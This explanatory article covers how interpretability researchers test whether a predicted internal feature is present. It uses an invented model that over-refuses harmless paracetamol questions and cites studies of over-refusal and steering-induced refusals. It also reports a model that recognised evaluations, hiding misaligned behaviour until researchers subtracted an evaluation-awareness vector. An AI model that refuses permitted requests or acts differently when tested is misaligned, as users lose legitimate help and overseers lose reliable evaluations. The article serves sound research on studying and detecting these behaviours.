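# Checking that a predicted feature is present before crediting a mechanistic explanation of model behaviour

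## What does a mechanistic explanation predict about the inside of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of neural networks to explain their behaviour. It is needed because engineers design a training procedure that automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the rules that result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to represent a concept across many units. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting candidate concepts from language models with billions of parameters.

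A mechanistic explanation attributes a behaviour to something inside the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that sets four conditions: the explanation must concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to real entities within it, give a step-by-step causal chain from cause to behaviour, and yield testable predictions. An explanation that names an entity therefore predicts that the entity can be found in the network. A presence check tests whether the entity appears on the inputs where it should and not on others.

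### Concepts and methods

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers called its **activations**. In a language model, each layer computes one list for every token (a word or fragment of a word). The list for "bridge" differs between a sentence about San Francisco and a sentence about dentistry.

A **feature** is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents in those numbers. Researchers usually think of it as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single axis, just as north-east is a direction on a map with north and east axes. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more active the feature is. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts this way,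 but that some models do not represent all concepts this way.

Networks also seem to represent more features than a layer has numbers, and a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), to approximate the activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a **latent**. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately using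 few latents, which doesn't guarantee that a latent matches a concept the model uses.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations on a thousand film reviews, label each review favourable or unfavourable, and fit a boundary between the two groups. If the boundary also correctly sorts reviews that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry information about whether a review is favourable.

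A **circuit** is a set of connected components that carry out one computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, in which some components detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one confirms that there are four right angles.

The remaining methods interfere with the computation. **Ablation** removes a feature or component to see what changes. **Steering** adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. **Activation patching** replaces activations from one input with those from another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If inserting activations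 from the second prompt into the first changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations carry what distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### An invented example: the "medical danger" feature

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chat model how many milligrams of paracetamol one standard tablet contains. The question is harmless and the answer is printed on the box, but the model declines. It also declines several similar questions, yet answers others that look much the same, such as how much caffeine is in a cup of coffee or how many paracetamol tablets come in a box. Someone proposes that the model declines because an internal "medical danger" feature is active.

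If *h* is the vector of activations at some layer while the model reads a request, and *v* is a unit vector in the feature's direction, then the feature's strength is the dot product *h·v*. The feature counts as active when its strength exceeds some threshold.

If the model declines requests because of the feature, the feature's strength should be above the threshold on those requests, since a feature that is inactive on a request cannot have produced the refusal. This prediction helps distinguish the explanation from a rival one, in which the model reacts to a drug name next to the word "milligrams" and does not represent danger at all.

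The feature's strength should be below the threshold on the similar requests that the model answered. If the feature is just as active on the question about the number of tablets in a box, it cannot account for the difference between the two outcomes. In that case, the label "medical danger" is probably wrong as well, because the feature may respond to medicine in general.

If the explanation is right, removing the feature should make the model give the number of milligrams. Replacing *h* with *h − (h·v)v* removes it by setting the strength along *v* to exactly zero, and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Alternatively, a trained habit of sending dosage questions to a doctor may cause the refusals, and the feature may only accompany them. In that case, the feature would still be active on every declined request and inactive on every answered one, but the model would keep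 declining after the feature was removed.

Real models decline some harmless requests, but a danger feature is not clearly the cause. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that one open model's activations for wrongly declined requests lay among those for answered requests of the same type, away from those for refused harmful requests.

### Presence, use and explanation

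The statement "the medical danger feature is behind the refusals" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the feature is *present*, meaning active on these requests. The second is that the model *uses* it, so that changing it would change the output in at least some circumstances. The third, which is the one people usually care about, is that the feature *explains this behaviour*, meaning that the model declines these requests because of the feature and would otherwise answer them.

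Models often contain information that they don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in the last layer of vision models that count objects, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, yet patching those parts no longer affected the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where a language model had picked the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct one 73.9 percent of the time in one condition, about 37 times the chance rate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

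A feature's presence in a model and the model's use of it are still related. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which studies truthful and deceptive answers to factual questions, ranks the same SAE latents in two ways, by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Many latents that mattered to the probe had little effect on the model's choice, but a smaller group consistently influenced both.

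Templeton and colleagues tested separately when a latent for code errors is active and whether it affects the model's behaviour. The latent responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, to similar bugs in two other programming languages, and to division by zero, but not to typos in ordinary English. This is good evidence about when the latent is active, but the researchers wrote that it did not yet show anything about behaviour. They then tested behaviour by steering, which means setting the latent's value directly. When they forced it to a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug. When they forced it strongly negative, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

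Even if the model uses a feature, that feature may not explain the behaviour. The medical danger feature might make the model add "ask your pharmacist" to its answers but play no part in its refusals. A harder problem is that several features may each be able to produce the same behaviour. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports steering the open model Llama 3 on harmless instructions. Adding a direction for harmfulness made it refuse up to 94 percent of them, and adding a separate direction for refusal made it refuse all of them. (In two other models the harmfulness direction was much less effective.) Since either direction can cause a refusal, successfully steering with one does not show which of them caused the model to refuse an ordinary request without steering.

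The presence check can refute an explanation more readily than it can confirm one. If the feature explains the refusals, it must be active on the declined requests. If it is inactive there, it did not produce those refusals, and the explanation normally fails. The exceptions include searches that miss a feature that is present, and results like those on the counting models, where patching the middle layers reversed answers although probes found little information about the count in them. Finding the feature active rules out only one way the explanation could be wrong, because the feature would also be active if it accompanied the refusals without causing them, or if it merely marked the topic. Ruling out those possibilities takes tests of causation.

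*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed Anthropic model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Both would produce the same output, but the two-step explanation predicts an intermediate representation of Texas. The researchers found one using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Suppressing the latents for Dallas weakened those for Texas, and replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Even so, they concluded that the model also uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so finding the Texas latents confirmed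 one explanation without ruling out the other. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, which makes this example a favourable one.

### Why the check gets skipped

Sharkey and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability research has commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. This is partly because validation takes a great deal of time and mental effort. Published papers also tend to leave out the rounds of guessing and testing that led to the final description, so readers rarely see how many attractive ideas failed.

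The larger reason to check for the predicted feature is that people usually come up with an explanation after seeing the behaviour. Someone sees the model decline a question about paracetamol and looks for an explanation. They settle on "medical danger", which fits the refusal because they chose it to fit. That feels like confirmation, but nobody has yet tested the explanation in a way that could show it to be wrong.

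Such stories are also easy to produce. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which researchers found plausible interpretations for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activations. In another study they cite, human annotators looked at the text that most strongly activated certain directions in the language model BERT, and they gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the text came from.

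Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network for competing explanations of its behaviour. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 different circuits inside the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns logical operations to neurons in a way that is consistent with their activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one simple function, most of them incompatible with one another, even though all of them passed a stricter test than matching the network's outputs. The number fell when the researchers trained networks on several functions at once, up to four, so more complex behaviour may allow fewer explanations. It is unknown whether the problem is as bad in large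 language models, though Méloux and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who expect it to disappear.

They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique so long as it predicts behaviour or gives engineers control over it. That is reasonable for some purposes, but less so in the paracetamol case, where the rival explanations call for different repairs. Suppressing a danger feature won't stop the refusals if they are caused by a drug name next to the word "milligrams".

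Looking inside a model can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". They found that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and that intervening on them there strongly affected which word came last. Because language models learn by predicting one word at a time, the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, and the finished couplet was consistent with that explanation. They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder failed to capture them or the model had not planned ahead.

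## What should be settled before anyone looks for the feature?

A presence check is easy to run and easy to spoil. A researcher who starts with the model's activations on the declined paracetamol questions will try a few layers, notice a latent that is active on most of the questions, read some text that activates it and decide that it means "medical danger". By then the data have shaped every choice in the test, so the test could hardly have failed. The remedy is to make the choices first and write them down. For the invented example, with invented numbers, the plan might be:

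1. The claim: the model declines harmless dosage questions because a direction in its activations is active on them, and that direction represents the risk that an answer could injure someone.
2. The detector: a probe that the researchers train on other requests, which doctors have sorted into risky and safe. It reads layer 20 at the last token of the request, and its threshold is the value that 5 percent of the safe requests exceed.
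3. The inputs: 40 dosage questions that the model declined, on which the feature must appear, and 40 of similar length, subject and wording that it answered, on which the feature must not appear.
4. The positive control: 40 requests that plainly carry medical risk, such as how much alcohol someone can drink with a particular sedative. The detector must report the feature on at least 36 of them, or the check ends without a verdict.
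5. The result that would count against the explanation: the detector reports the feature on fewer than 30 of the declined questions, or on more than 10 of the answered ones.
6. The look: the researchers run the detector on the 80 questions, once.

### What goes wrong when a step waits

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for a property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two with terms from philosophy. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the information (here a direction), and the content is what it represents (here medical risk). If a claim leaves either one vague, a researcher can reinterpret it so that it seems consistent with a result that should have counted against it. For example, if the direction is active on the question about how many tablets come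 in a box, the researcher can keep the vehicle and change the content from "medical risk" to "medicine".

Whether the feature is one latent or a pattern spread over many is also a guess. Hu and colleagues cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was selective by itself. The two possibilities lead to different predictions, and someone who has not chosen between them beforehand can count either result as a success.

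The detector offers even more room. A model with 32 layers, read at 12 token positions with three kinds of detector and four thresholds, allows 4,608 versions of the same check. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of succeeding by luck, produce at least one success 64 percent of the time. Neighbouring layers carry similar activations, so the 4,608 versions amount to far fewer independent attempts, but a reader who sees only the version that worked can't tell how many there were. (Putting a network that lacks the mechanism through the same search gives an idea of how often luck succeeds.)

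Choosing a detector means accepting its assumptions about features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are linear and rarely active. Some popular SAE designs also build in the assumption that a feature is not usually both weak and important. If medical danger is weakly active but still decisive, such an SAE is poorly suited to finding it. Researchers need to consider this before the search, when they can still pick another detector, because raising it only after a negative result would be making an excuse.

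The choice of inputs determines which rival explanations the check can rule out. One rival was that the model reacts to a drug name next to the word "milligrams". If all 40 declined questions have that wording and few of the answered ones do, a detector for the wording would pass as well as a detector for danger. The plan therefore needs some risky requests that name no drug, such as "Can I go to sleep after hitting my head?", and some harmless requests that have the wording, such as "Which museum displays the first 500-milligram paracetamol tablet?" People also have to label the risk without knowing what the model did, since calling a request risky because the model declined it would make the check circular.

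Researchers who pick their inputs after seeing the activations can find a reason to drop each awkward case, such as that a declined question was not really about dosage or that an answered one was borderline. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a geometric property of SAE features in Google's Gemma models, avoids this problem by rejecting candidates only on geometric checks made before the measurement. The result was the opposite of the prediction the researchers had set out to support. Because the analysis was already fixed, the reversal is hard to attribute to choices made to get a particular result.

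People who leave the positive control until later tend to run it only when they dislike the result, so they question a detector that finds nothing but not one that finds the feature. Running the control first applies the same doubt to both outcomes. When an instrument or intervention fails its validity test, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies which rules survive a model's training, marks the prediction "unscoreable" and never counts it as a pass or a failure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automatic scores for feature explanations, similarly records an effect as "not shown" because the result missed the threshold it had set, and warns that its scorer could not resolve the ranking at that sample size.

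The researcher should set a numerical pass mark for the explanation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a statement such as "this MLP feature fires on noun-adjective sequences", with no such mark, gives a sceptic no way to tell a real mechanism from a story that fits noise. If the claim misses a mark that has already been set, the researcher cannot weaken the claim unnoticed. The paper credits three of its most useful results to marks that made failures obvious. One result was that, towards the end of training, the estimates from attribution patching, an approximation to activation patching that takes less compute, ran opposite to the measured effects of patching.

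In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, the researchers wrote a short but detailed plan for each model. They committed it to git, which records successive versions of files, before computing any result on the held-out data. The plan fixed the data split, the layers, the method for finding the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. The researchers then tested each prediction once on the held-out data and reported the misses too.

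In the paracetamol case the researchers must run the model on all 80 questions to learn which ones it declines, so they will know its answers before they write the plan. That does no harm as long as they haven't yet looked at the activations.

### Six levels of claim

A plan should also state how strong a conclusion its result could support. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, distinguishes six levels of strength. Level 2 uses R², which is calculated by dividing the decoder's mean squared error by the feature's variance and subtracting the result from 1. R² equals 1 when the decoder recovers the feature's value perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average.

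| Level | Evidence it needs | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a stated predictor that does not use the activations | A decoder predicts the doctors' risk ratings better than the average rating does |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a stated tolerance ε | A linear probe reads the degree of risk with an R² of at least 0.9 |
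| 3. Identification | The researchers recover the feature's direction itself from samples of activations, apart from its sign and scale | The direction they find is the one for danger, and not a blend of danger and medicine |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | The model declines the same questions when it runs on the SAE's version of the layer |
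| 5. Causal deployment | Ablation or steering moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the danger direction makes the model answer, by way of the later components that the explanation names |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the internal and behavioural effects of changes that nobody used in building it | The account predicts what adding the danger direction will do to the caffeine question, and to which later features, before anyone tries it |

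The check planned above can support a level 2 claim at most. "The model declines because of the medical danger feature" is a level 5 claim, or level 6 if it is meant to describe the whole computation. Writing the level down beforehand makes it harder to publish a level 5 claim with only level 2 evidence.

Shi and colleagues use a small example to show why level 2 has to name the kind of decoder. Adapted to the paracetamol case, the example is a single number *h* that carries two rare features. It goes up by 1 when a request is medically risky and down by 1 when the request is about poetry, and each happens independently with probability *p*. One decoder takes the positive part of *h* as the risk and the negative part as the poetry. It is wrong only when both features occur and cancel out, so its R² is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 0.99 when *p* is 1 percent. A linear decoder for risk has an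 R² of at most 0.5, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in *h* comes from poetry. Someone who tried only a linear decoder might conclude that the model does not represent risk.

Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting those below it. A probe may read a value accurately even though several sets of directions fit the activations equally well, which satisfies level 2 but not level 3. Level 4 may also be met without level 6, when a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour but does not reproduce its computation.

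Hu and colleagues cover much of the same ground with a set of principles, organised as questions to return to. One principle separates information that a network represents from information that it uses, which is roughly the gap between levels 2 and 5. The next separates whether a component matters from what it does, a distinction that level 5 mostly leaves out. In their example, suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover, because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which operation a component performs and to predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

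Two further principles concern how the components depend on one another and which parts of the account persist across conditions. On persistence, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained separately on the same model can have different individual latents that span much the same subspace. None of the six levels requires that kind of stability, while functional substitution, which is one of the levels, has no clear counterpart among the principles. Hu and colleagues also treat dependence on measurement as underlying everything else, noting that activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they use. The levels are more useful for deciding what claims a finished result supports, and the principles are more useful for deciding what to test next.

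### Why an explanation has to be able to fail

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it could fail a test. They start from the view that a trained network has internal structure that produces its behaviour, whether or not anyone has described it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it implies match the network's activations at each layer. Two explanations can predict all the same outputs but imply different intermediate states. If an explanation predicts nothing about those states, researchers can't check it against the network or distinguish it from what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a "just-so story". *Evaluating Explanations* also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it.

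Being falsifiable in principle isn't enough, because people can patch an explanation each time it fails. Suppose the danger feature is missing on five declined questions about aspirin. "The feature causes the refusals, except for aspirin" fits the data again. To penalise such patches, *Evaluating Explanations* borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary, and defines it with the score

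hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that explanation *E* assigns to the data it was built on and *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score. The aspirin exception raises the first term and also the second, so it must buy enough accuracy to pay for its own complexity. SAEs invite a less visible patch. When no latent fits, a researcher can train a larger dictionary and look again, and *Evaluating Explanations* treats enlarging the dictionary without clear justification as a sign of an ad hoc explanation.

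As *Evaluating Explanations* acknowledges, there is no agreed measure of complexity for explanations of neural networks. Writing the prediction down first is cruder, but it works without one. If the aspirin exception is added only after the result, it is a patch rather than a prediction, and it needs new data.

### The case against fixing things in advance

Much of what researchers find inside a model is interesting because nobody expected it. If they had planned only around what they expected of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets, they might never have looked for "rabbit" at the line break. An SAE with 34 million latents is useful largely because it finds candidates that no one would have listed. Strictly requiring a hypothesis first would forbid this work or reduce it to a formality.

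A plan can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. If they commit to checking layer 20 but the model represents danger at layer 12, they will miss the feature. Williams and colleagues give this worry a philosophical basis. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and think the right level of description depends on what the researchers want to do. On that view, researchers who choose the parts before exploring the network don't yet know enough to choose well.

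The pragmatists object instead to treating the truth of an explanation as the thing to test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, objective tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a practical goal. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 percent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Nanda, stresses that simple steering did better there than more complex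 methods.

The team also draws on its own disappointing work with SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations, and it now thinks it learned little from those scores. It learned more by predicting that probes built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data and finding this largely false. An SAE can therefore do well on the field's internal measures and still perform poorly in practice. A pragmatist would worry that a presence check risks becoming another internal measure, and would care little whether "medical danger" is the right name for a vector if it stops the needless refusals and does no harm elsewhere.

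This is persuasive if the goal is only to build a tool, but a company that only tests its vector on new requests hasn't explained the refusals. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal states from its activations, may be useful, but that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". In the Sonnet example, the steering changed the test results, but the interpretation that the zero was misleading also depends on what the vector represents, which needs its own evidence.

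The pragmatists' position is also closer to advance prediction than their objection suggests. They write that they have found it easy to fool themselves, and the SAE result they learned most from was a failed prediction. They would specify task performance in advance, whereas a presence check specifies where and when a feature should appear.

### Exploring on some data and confirming on other data

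Exploration and advance prediction conflict only if both have to use the same data. Suppose the researchers have 300 declined questions and 300 answered ones. They can explore half of each set freely, trying every layer and renaming the feature as often as they like, and so discover that danger shows up at layer 12 and not at layer 20. They then write the plan and run it once on the other half. The test has fewer examples but is still valid. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends something similar for curiosity-driven projects, with a time limit on the exploration and a proxy task to validate the findings.

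A failed prediction needn't end the project either. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of how merged models break down, kept every version of its design document. After an early test had been run, the researchers kept its verdict under the old rules and wrote new hypotheses and pass criteria for the next experiments before any data from those experiments existed. Of the fourteen predictions in the original study, seven held, four failed and three had split outcomes. This record shows that the predictions could fail, though it doesn't prove that the seven are true. In *Natural Ungrokking*, two of the seven results that the researchers had named as refutations occurred. Its researchers also trained more copies of their networks from new random starting points and left them unexamined for a later replication to test. Analyses thought of late are still useful if they are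 labelled, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* marks several of its own as post hoc.

Testing an explanation on separate data protects against fitting it to noise, but does much less against a confound present in both halves of the data. If every declined question in the first half puts a drug name next to "milligrams", those in the second half will too, and the wrong explanation will pass on both. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes new data that the researchers could easily have met before from data that they seek out because the explanation might fail there. The questions about the head injury and the museum are of the second kind, and a random split would never have produced them. A plan written in advance can also set too lenient a pass mark. If the plan had required the feature on only 10 of the 40 declined questions, with no limit on how many answered questions could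 have it, a detector for almost any medical word could have passed.

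## Is the feature that was found the one that was predicted?

Suppose that in the paracetamol check, a latent labelled "medical danger" is active on 37 of the 40 declined questions and on only 4 of the answered ones. The latent separates the two groups, but it is the predicted feature only if its label is right. Training an SAE produces numbered latents without labels, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

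### How a latent gets its label

The usual way to label a latent is to run a large collection of text through the model, find the passages that activate the latent most, and look for what they share. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), for example, researchers gave GPT-4o the ten passages that most strongly activated a latent and ten random passages that did not activate it, and asked for a short description of the difference. (Their SAE took numerical summaries of text as input, not a language model's activations, but the labelling works the same way.) In 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million latents in GPT-2 at about $1,300 with an open model, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo,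 Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline that also scores the descriptions.

Another way is to contrast texts that have some property with texts that lack it, and keep the latents whose activity differs most between the two sets. Researchers then tend to name these latents after the contrast.

A latent's label can be broader than what the latent detects. The passages that activate the latent most strongly don't show what activates it weakly or what narrowly fails to activate it. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that assesses the evidence for SAE features, also argues that confirming a label with the passages that suggested it is circular. A latent labelled "deception" should also be inactive on sarcasm and fiction, but researchers rarely check this.

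Two sets of text chosen for a contrast always differ in more than one respect. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, sorted a model's attempts at problems into good and bad reasoning according to the reward each had earned in training. A small subset of latents separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score (which is 1 for perfectly distinct clusters) of 0.79, but these latents were largely tracking whether the model had finished. A simple classifier given only the words of the attempts could rank a good one above a bad one 75 to 83 percent of the time. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer were alone enough to do so 70 percent of the time. Nearly all the good attempts had a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the bad ones.

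*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) may have a similar problem. It labels one latent a "reasoning monitor" and reports that suppressing the most active latents sharply reduced the mathematical typesetting in the model's output and almost eliminated boxed answers. The paper concludes that the model handles reasoning and formatting together. A simpler possibility is that these latents represent formal mathematical writing, which is common wherever models reason about mathematics.

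### The BERT illusion

Researchers found this problem in single neurons before SAEs came into use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reported the finding mentioned earlier, that annotators gave one direction different meanings depending on the dataset. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have seen a neuron with a simple, consistent meaning and had no reason to doubt it.

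Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest distinguishing directions that match a concept throughout the model's activations from directions that match it only within one dataset. BERT's activations differ enough between datasets to reveal which one a sentence came from, so the sentences furthest along a direction may share something only because they come from the same dataset. However, the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) notes evidence that some directions in BERT keep their meaning across datasets.

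*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern means more when the examples come from a diverse collection of texts. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

### Testing latents for "reasoning"

Many current language models write out a chain of thought, working through a problem in text before they answer. Several teams have reported latents that represent this reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents found by contrast deserve that name. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

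- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It is not active on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It remains active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each at most 64 tokens long. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average highest activations, divided by their pooled standard deviation. In each configuration, usually a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the highest *d*.

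These candidates separated reasoning passages from ordinary ones only moderately well. Their average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main runs, which is medium to large by convention. But in one configuration, Ma and colleagues also picked the 100 latents that best ranked reasoning passages above ordinary ones, and these ranked a random pair correctly only 67 percent of the time on average. The candidates also depended on the dataset, as the BERT neurons' meanings did. In the Gemma 3 models, the 100 latents chosen with mathematics problems and the 100 chosen with general questions had only 11 to 32 in common.

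The researchers next tested whether words alone could activate a candidate latent. They found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them, typically three, into passages of web text. They tried eight variants, such as placing the tokens at the front, scattering them, or including the words that usually come before them. For each variant, they calculated Cohen's *d* between 500 altered passages and 500 unaltered ones. They classified the latent as "token-driven" if its largest *d* was 0.8 or more, and as at least weakly so if it was 0.2 or more. With 500 passages on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2, even as the largest of eight.

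Inserted tokens activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates in the 14 main configurations. Across all 22, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking latents, the range was 43 to 96 percent. These figures count weak effects, and the share with large effects varies a great deal between models:

| Model | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with any effect |
|---|---|---|
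| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

A few words are enough to strongly activate about half of the supposed reasoning latents in Gemma 3 4B, but hardly any in the two Gemma 2 models.

Ma and colleagues then looked for counterexamples to the candidates that had passed this test, taking at most 20 candidates from each configuration. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the tokens and passages that most activated a latent and asked what pattern the latent might be detecting. Gemini then wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, which counted as counterexamples if they activated the latent above half of its maximum on real reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had most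 activated the latent, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B was highly active on a passage that multiplied 63 by 400 in stages. Gemini's proposed explanation was that the latent detects words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The latent was then highly active on instructions for packing china, which included "I need to wrap the plates separately", and almost inactive on a paraphrase of the arithmetic passage.

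None of the 248 latents examined in the main runs or the 126 examined in the additional runs met all the criteria. Another 116 latents in the main runs had passed the insertion test, but the researchers did not examine them further.

The earlier questions about the museum and the head injury would put a "medical danger" latent through much the same two tests.

### Why an SAE might learn "wait" instead of backtracking

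Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this kind of mistake. In their model, the activations on a reasoning passage combine a verbal cue that hardly changes between passages, such as the word "wait", with everything that does change, such as the phrasing and the way the argument divides into steps. The cue lies along a single direction, while the rest is spread at random over many. Training penalises the total activity of the SAE's latents. The optimal SAE therefore reduces the strength along every direction by a fixed amount and drops any direction that was weaker than that amount.

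As an invented example, suppose the cue has a strength of 1, and the varied part also has a total strength of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, with roughly 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each direction's strength, the cue survives with a strength of 0.8. About 95 of the other 100 directions disappear, leaving only about 1 percent of the varied part's energy (its squared length). If the same content were spread over four directions, about half of its energy would survive. The theorem is that, for a fixed penalty, the surviving energy shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar companion result holds for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

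The model assumes that reasoning passages have only the cue in common. If a network had one direction for "the plan has just changed", whatever the wording, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". So the theorem explains how an SAE could lose reasoning that has no fixed direction, but it doesn't show whether reasoning in a real network has one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and the evidence has to come from those experiments.

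### How much the result rules out

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are strict. A latent that responds both to reasoning and to the vocabulary of reasoning fails them, even though it carries some information about reasoning. Such latents may well be common, because people and models usually signal a change of mind with words like "wait" and "but".

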